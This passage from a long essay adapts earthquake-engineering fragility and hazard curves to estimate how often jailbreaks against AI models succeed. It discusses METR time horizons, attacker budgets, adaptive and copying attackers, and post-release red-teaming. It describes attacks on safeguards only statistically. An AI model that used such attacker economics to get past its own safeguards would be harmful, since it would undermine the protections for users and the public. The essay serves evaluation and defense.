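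An AI evaluator can calculate a similar number by finding the intensity at which the upper confidence limit for the failure rate reaches 5 percent. In the test with 300 trials, this intensity is about 1.0. With ten times as many trials and the same failure rates, it would be about 1.2. This gives developers a reason to test more. A median or an area doesn't, because its expected value is the same for any number of trials. The confidence limit covers only the attacks and prompts in the test, so a new method of attack could still lower the number sharply.

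For most safety failures, a cautious low-percentile intensity is probably the best single summary, because a widely used model is under weak stress far more often than strong stress. An evaluator who expects determined attackers should also report the failure rate at a high intensity.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known summary of this kind is the 50 percent time horizon, which measures capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives models tasks that people have also completed and records how long the people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. If failing a task is the limit state and human working time is the intensity measure, the horizon is the median of a fragility curve. METR fits a logistic curve over the logarithm of task length rather than a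 lognormal curve.

Here too, a single point does not show the slope of the curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. A lognormal curve through these two points has a dispersion of about 2, which makes it very flat. At 99 percent success, the horizon would be about one minute on the lognormal curve and about half a minute on a logistic one.

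In the same post, the curves for Grok 4 and o3 probably cross. At 50 percent, Grok 4 led o3 by 1 hour 50 minutes to 1 hour 32. But o3 and Claude 4 Opus held the record at 80 percent before GPT-5, at 20 minutes. If the curves do cross, someone who needed reliable work on short tasks would have ranked Grok 4 and o3 differently from someone who read the headline figure.

In January, METR (2026) explained that the time horizon measures how much human labor a model can replace with a 50 percent success rate, and that models usually finish much faster than people. Readers often mistake the horizon for the length of time a model can work alone. METR also stressed how imprecise the figure is. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

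The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, from about 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test has few very long tasks, and for many of them the time a human would need is a guess. The model also solved so many of the tasks that there were too few failures to determine the upper part of the curve. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In March, METR (2026) noted that the results were also becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis. Correcting one modeling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

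Critics have found problems with the fit and the scale of METR's logistic curves. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a 50 percent time horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours. Its failures on every task of two to four hours lowered the whole curve. Plotting the observed success rates next to the curve would have made the misfit obvious.

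In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian wants horizons published with diagnostic plots that show such flat stretches.

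METR revised the measure in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks, which should supply some of the missing failures, and more open-ended ones. The limit state is harder to define for open-ended tasks because a computer can't check the answer. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged that none were useful. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

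### What a reported curve should state

A reader can check a fragility curve, or compare it with another one, only if its publisher supplies the following:

- The exact version of the model, with its system prompt, filters, tools and sampling settings, and the dates of the test.
- The written criterion for failure, including the cut-off if the judge gives graded scores.
- The judge, and its error rates on human-labeled responses at each intensity.
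- The source and number of base prompts, the population they represent, and the failure rate without any attack or pressure.
- The intensity measure and its unit, how the evaluator calculated it for each trial, and whether the levels form a ratio scale or only an order.
- The attack methods, the attacker's skill and access, and whether attempts were independent or part of one conversation.
- The levels tested, when the evaluator chose them, and any levels or results she left out.
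- The number of prompts, trials and failures at each level, and how many prompts had not failed when testing stopped.
- The fitted formula, including any floor or ceiling, its parameters, and confidence intervals that account for repeated prompts.
- The part of the curve that lies outside the tested range.
- The range used for any summary number, and the intensity at which the curves of compared models cross.
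- The rate of wrongful refusals on harmless requests at the same intensities.

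## From the curve to an estimate of risk when attackers adapt

An owner deciding whether to reinforce a building wants to know how often it will fail. That rate depends on the building's fragility curve and on the hazard curve, H(x), which gives the yearly rate of shaking stronger than x. AI evaluators can make the same calculation if they can estimate how many attackers there are and how much effort each will make. But the method assumes that loads don't depend on the structure, which is false when attackers adapt to a model's defenses.

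### Failures per year

The yearly number of earthquakes with an intensity between x and a slightly higher value is the small drop in the hazard curve between those two points, |dH(x)|. A fraction P(failure | x) of them cause failure. Adding up all intensities gives the risk integral:

failures per year = ∫ P(failure | x) · |dH(x)|.

An engineer can also start from the building's capacity. If the capacity is c, the building fails whenever shaking exceeds c, which happens H(c) times a year. The average of H(c) over all possible capacities equals the integral above.

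This second approach gives a simple formula when the hazard curve follows a power law,

H(x) = k₀ · x^(−k).

Here k₀ is the yearly rate of shaking above an intensity of 1, and k is the steepness of the hazard curve. For lognormal capacities with median θ and dispersion β, the average of c^(−k) is θ^(−k) · exp(k²β²/2), so

failures per year = k₀ · θ^(−k) · exp(k²β²/2).

*Accurate application and higher-order solutions of the SAC/FEMA probabilistic format* (Vamvatsikos, 2012) attributes this formula to Cornell and colleagues (2002). *Extension of Seismic Zonation Maps for Design at Any Preselected Failure Probability* (Hadjian) derives it step by step from a 1994 report by Kennedy and Short.

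The part k₀ · θ^(−k) is the yearly rate of shaking stronger than the median θ. The exponential factor corrects for the dispersion β. It equals 1 for a building that always fails at exactly θ and grows quickly with β.

We can check this against one of Baker's examples, which uses θ = 1, β = 0.4, k = 3 and k₀ = 0.00012, so shaking stronger than the median occurs about once in 8,300 years. The exponential factor is exp(0.72), or 2.05, which raises the failure rate to 0.000246 per year, or once in about 4,100 years. Over 50 years the probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−50 × 0.000246), or 1.2 percent, which matches Baker's figure.

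Dispersion doubles the rate in this example because the building sometimes fails in shaking weaker than the median, and weak shaking is much more common than strong shaking. The share of failures that occur below the median is

Φ(kβ) − ½ · exp(−k²β²/2),

which comes to 64 percent here. The share passes one half when kβ is above about 0.93. Baker's other power-law hazard curve has k = 2, and with the same building only 43 percent of failures occur below the median. Even then, the intensity that contributes most to the total is about 0.8, below the median of 1.

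The dispersion therefore has a large effect on the yearly rate. Hadjian calculates that if two structures have the same median, one with a dispersion of 0.2 would fail about once in 900 years and one with a dispersion of 0.6 about once in 100 years.

Real hazard curves bend downward on logarithmic axes, so a single power law fits only part of their range. Vamvatsikos tested the formula for a site in Los Angeles and a structure with a median capacity of 2 g and a dispersion of 0.5. The exact rate was 0.0015 failures per year. The formula gave 0.0050, more than three times the exact rate, when he used the slope of the hazard curve at the median capacity. It gave 0.0014 when he used the slope between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations below the median, where more of the failures originate. According to *Error estimation of closed-form solution for annual rate of structural collapse*, the power-law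 assumption causes more of the formula's error than the assumption of lognormal capacities.

### Counting attackers by budget

For an AI system, the hazard curve could count attackers by how much they are willing to spend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000/x attackers a year have a budget of more than x dollars (k₀ = 1000 and k = 1). So ten have more than $100, and one has more than $1,000. Each attacker makes one attack a year and commits the whole budget to it.

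Two models both have a median of $100, so a $100 attack on either succeeds half the time. The first has a dispersion of 1, and the formula gives 10 · exp(0.5), or about 16 successful attacks a year. The second has a dispersion of 2, which gives 10 · exp(2), or about 74. An evaluator who reported only the median would call the models equally safe, although the second has more than four times as many successful attacks.

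| Attacker's budget | Attackers per year | Successes, dispersion 1 | Successes, dispersion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | no limit | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| $1 to $10 | 900 | 0.5 | 29.3 |
| $10 to $100 | 90 | 8.3 | 20.4 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Over $1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| All budgets | | 16.5 | 73.9 |

The second model is slightly safer against attackers with more than $100. Its additional failures come from the many people who spend very little. 91 percent of the successful attacks on it cost less than the median, compared with 54 percent for the first model.

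The top row of the table shows a weakness of the power law, which implies an unlimited number of attackers with tiny budgets. If no attacker has a budget below $1, the second model's total falls from 74 to 56 and the first model's stays at 16, so the second model is still more than three times as risky.

The steepness of the hazard curve matters even more. If ten attackers still have more than $100 but k is 0.5, the formula gives 11 successes a year for the first model and 16 for the second. If k is 1.5, it gives 31 and 900. The ratio between the models ranges from 1.5 to 29 depending on k, which no test of the models can measure. An error in k₀ affects a comparison less, because doubling the number of attackers at every budget doubles both totals.

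The second model's total also depends on a part of its fragility curve that is hard to measure, because the model fails only about 1 percent of the time at a budget of $1.

### Where the number of attackers comes from

Seismologists can draw a hazard curve from records of past earthquakes and geological traces of earlier ones. AI developers have no comparable record. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk analyst, contrasts the years or decades of failure data that engineers usually have with the benchmarks available to AI companies.

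Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a method close to the engineers' calculation. It uses time instead of money and covers novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A time-cost curve, which gives a novice's probability of causing large-scale harm after spending a given amount of time on the attempt, plays the role of the fragility curve. A "willingness to pay" distribution, which describes how much time novices will spend, plays the role of the hazard curve. They would estimate this distribution partly from surveys of experts.

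The developer in their example first hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each tester fulfills in a given time. If the system would have banned a tester's account, the developer adds the time it takes to get a new one. These results show how much longer a novice would need with safeguards in place than with an assistant that answers everything. The developer shifts the time-cost curve accordingly, combines it with the willingness-to-pay distribution, and subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had released the assistant.

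To estimate the risk a release adds, an evaluator has to subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without the assistant, a step that the calculation for a building doesn't need. If 100 novices a year make an attempt, and on average 0.1 percent would succeed without the assistant and 0.2 percent with it, the release adds one successful attack every ten years. An evaluator who counted every harmful answer as a failure would miss this distinction, because many of those answers give attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

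Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer, so they don't estimate the risk of any real system. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do produce estimates, for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of their models has four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

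They first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimated how the factors would change as AI systems improved on two cybersecurity benchmarks. For one of the nine models, nine experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight, language models replaced the experts. A computer simulation repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the resulting distributions and multiplied the values together, which shows the uncertainty of the total as well as its average.

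In seven of the nine scenarios, AI's capabilities at the time increased the estimated damage. No single factor was the main cause. AI added attackers and attempts in some scenarios and made attacks more likely to succeed or more harmful in others, so a test that measures only the probability of success would miss part of the increase.

The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success than about probabilities. Better fragility curves would reduce the uncertainty in only one of the four factors, which is not the one the experts disagreed about most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions but hope specific numbers will help experts find where they disagree.

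### Attackers choose their targets

Counterterrorism analysts have argued about this kind of calculation for years. The US Department of Homeland Security divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. In one common version, analysts multiply the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the resulting loss (consequence). Threat corresponds to the hazard curve and vulnerability to the fragility curve.

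The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were close to the state of the art. For terrorism, it concluded that the product of the three factors is "not an adequate calculation tool". The factors aren't independent, because a weakly defended target attracts more attacks. Analysts can partly correct for this by estimating each factor conditional on the others, but they can't easily represent feedback, where a change to one factor changes the rest.

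Norman Rasmussen, who had led a major study of reactor accidents, raised the objection in 1976, before the department existed. He warned that the study's assumption of random failures would not hold for deliberate human action. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk the most.

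Suppose the invented attackers can use either of two equally capable models, A with a median of $100 and B with a median of $1,000, both with a dispersion of 1. If attacks hit the two models at random, as earthquakes hit buildings, about 9 a year would succeed. If the attackers all choose A, 16 a year succeed, and improving B makes no difference. If A's developer then raises A's median to $10,000, A's curve predicts about one success every six years. But the attackers move to B, where they succeed about 1.6 times a year. Improving A therefore cuts successes by about 90%, but about ten times as many remain as A's curve predicts.

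Attackers can also investigate a target before they commit to it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000 or the deaths from both to 200,000. A defender who relied on a standard analysis would expect the attacker to choose B and would concentrate on B.

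Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. In the 40 percent of cases where it won't, he switches to A. Concentrating on B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves 576,000. The probabilities in the standard analysis were correct, but it led to the wrong choice because it left out what the attacker would learn. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can often learn a lot with little effort, by trying an attack on harmless requests or on a similar open model.

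Publishing an analysis of attacks can change the attacker's behavior, whereas publishing a fragility curve does not change the probability of an earthquake. Brown and Cox describe one attacker who always tries the attack that the defender's published study ranks as most likely to succeed, and another who avoids the top-ranked attacks because he expects the defender to have prepared for them. A public list of the cheapest models to break, such as FAR.AI's, could also influence which models people attack.

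Vulnerability is also hard to estimate from past attacks because attackers can wait for a good opportunity. Those who wait succeed more often than those who act at once, even against the same defenses. If only attackers with a nearly certain method try, a developer will find few attempts and a high success rate in its logs, and that rate will be a poor guide to how often a typical attempt would succeed.

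### Attackers learn and share what they find

A model's fragility curve can shift even when the model stays the same, because attackers get better, whereas a building's curve changes slowly through aging or repairs. Clymer and colleagues expect such shifts as more people start to look for weaknesses and as jailbreaks spread through social media and black markets. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that adaptive testing has already overturned several reports of near-perfect defenses.

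In the budget example, suppose attackers' progress halves the first model's median every six months. The yearly rate of successes is proportional to 1/θ, so it quadruples by the end of the first year. That year's total is about 36 successes, more than twice the 16 that the evaluator predicted on the day of release from a correct curve.

Sharing jailbreaks violates the assumptions of the engineering calculation more seriously, because the formula for the 50-year risk treats failures as independent events that occur at a steady rate. If 16 successes a year were independent, nearly every year would have between 8 and 25. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each year that someone posts a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it. This adds 20 successes a year on average, more than the 16 from independent attackers. But it adds none in 49 years out of 50, so several years of observation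 would probably not reveal it.

All users of an AI service may be talking to identical copies of one model, so a method that works on one copy can work on all of them. Earthquakes also damage many buildings at once, and insurers have to allow for that, but the buildings have different capacities and some survive. Once one attacker has found a method, others can copy it with almost no effort. A fragility curve that counts the effort of a full search for every attacker doesn't describe those who copy.

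### A search can only overestimate capacity

Even before any attacker adapts, a measured curve can make a model look safer than it is. When Scionis and colleagues measure an image's capacity, they search for a small change that works, but the search may miss a smaller one. The recorded capacity is therefore either correct or too high.

Testing more images doesn't remove this error. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, but these errors all go in the same direction, so the measured failure rate at each size of change is at or below the true worst-case rate. The yearly estimate is also too low, since H(c) falls as c rises. If every recorded capacity is 1.5 times the true one, the calculation understates the risk by a factor of 1.5^k, which is 1.5 when k is 1 and about 3.4 when k is 3.

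Scionis and colleagues reduce the error by combining many attacks, but nobody knows how much error remains. A classifier may score well because its defense is strong or because the attacks were weak, and the test results look the same in both cases.

The same applies to language models when an evaluator searches for the working prompt that takes the least effort. Any false alarms from the judge raise the measured failure rate, which may hide the error but doesn't correct it. An engineer's simulation of a building can also be wrong, but it has no built-in tendency to make the building look stronger.

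How much the error matters depends on who is attacking. Attackers who use the same public tools as the evaluator will do about as well as the measured curve predicts. Only someone with a better search method will find the smaller changes, or the lower-effort prompts, that the evaluator missed.

### Estimates that depend on stated conditions

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of probabilities against adversaries. They argue that analysts can estimate probabilities conditional on current defenses and on what they know about terrorists' aims and abilities. After a new defense is added, analysts should show new estimates next to the old ones, because they rarely know whether the adversary has noticed the change.

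Ezell and colleagues also point out that estimates given in words instead of numbers can be misunderstood. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". The official responsible meant odds of 65 to 35 in favor, his readers at the State Department assumed much lower odds, and his coauthors had meant anything from 20 to 80 percent. A phrase such as "moderately robust to jailbreaks" leaves just as much room for misunderstanding.

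In their reply, Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model attackers, but object to the claim that conditional probabilities work the same way for attackers as for earthquakes. They recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker knows consider every set of attack probabilities that fits the facts and choose the defense with the smallest worst-case loss. In their example, concentrating on attack B leads to between 60,000 and 342,000 expected deaths, depending on what the attacker can find out. Protecting against both attacks leads to between 120,000 and 144,000, so it is the safer choice.

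An AI evaluator can follow both recommendations. The fragility curve applies to a stated set of attacks, prompts and attacker skills, and within those limits she can use it to show that one version of a model is harder to break than another. For the yearly rate, she can repeat the calculation with several plausible hazard curves and publish the range. In the budget example, the model with the larger dispersion had more successful attacks at all three values of k, so she can rank the two models without an exact count of attackers. That model's totals ran from 16 to 900, which is much too wide a range to publish as one number.

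False precision is a danger in these risk estimates. The National Research Council criticized a calculation that scored the protection of facilities in Chicago at 52.48 before an improvement and 68.78 after it, and reported a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability. If each score were accurate only to within 20 percent, the facilities could have been better protected before the improvement than after it. Even mature assessments of natural hazards are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10.

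### Deterrence and repeated testing

Because attackers can choose, defenders can also try to deter them, which is impossible with earthquakes. Ehghaghi and colleagues expect real attackers to have limited budgets and to look for a good return, so a developer could protect a model by making attacks expensive as well as by making them fail. An imperfect defense would then be enough against most attackers if breaking it cost more than they would gain.

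The fragility curve can show where that point lies. An attacker who spends x dollars expects to gain P(failure | x) times the value of a success, so the attack is worthwhile only if that value exceeds x / P(failure | x). For the first model in the budget example, with a median of $100 and a dispersion of 1, this ratio is lowest at a budget of about $74, where it equals $194. An attacker who values a success at less than $194 can't expect to profit at any budget. The second model has the same median but a dispersion of 2, which lowers the threshold to $74, because an attacker can spend $4 for a 6 percent chance of success.

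Deterrence doesn't work on people who attack for fun or out of conviction, unless they run out of money or time. An attacker who gives up on one model may also turn to a weaker one, in which case the developer has moved the risk rather than reduced it.

Evaluators can also measure the curve again. In the proposal by Clymer and colleagues, the red team continues to look for weaknesses after release, using the same forums and black markets as attackers. The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Each new result updates the risk estimate. If the estimate approaches a limit set in advance, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access.

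Repeated testing works well against gradual change. If attackers' progress halves the median every six months, as in the earlier example, the median falls by about 11 percent a month, and monthly tests would detect the trend long before the risk doubled. But a published jailbreak can make the last test obsolete immediately. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to calculate how much risk would build up if the safeguards suddenly stopped working and took about a month to repair.

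In the budget example, 1,000 attackers a year have more than $1. If all of them could succeed while a jailbreak circulated, taking a month to fix it would allow about 83 successful attacks, five times the number the first model's curve predicts for a whole year. Fixing it within a day would limit the number to about 3. Both figures hold only if attackers arrive at a steady rate, but news of a working jailbreak would probably bring more of them at once.
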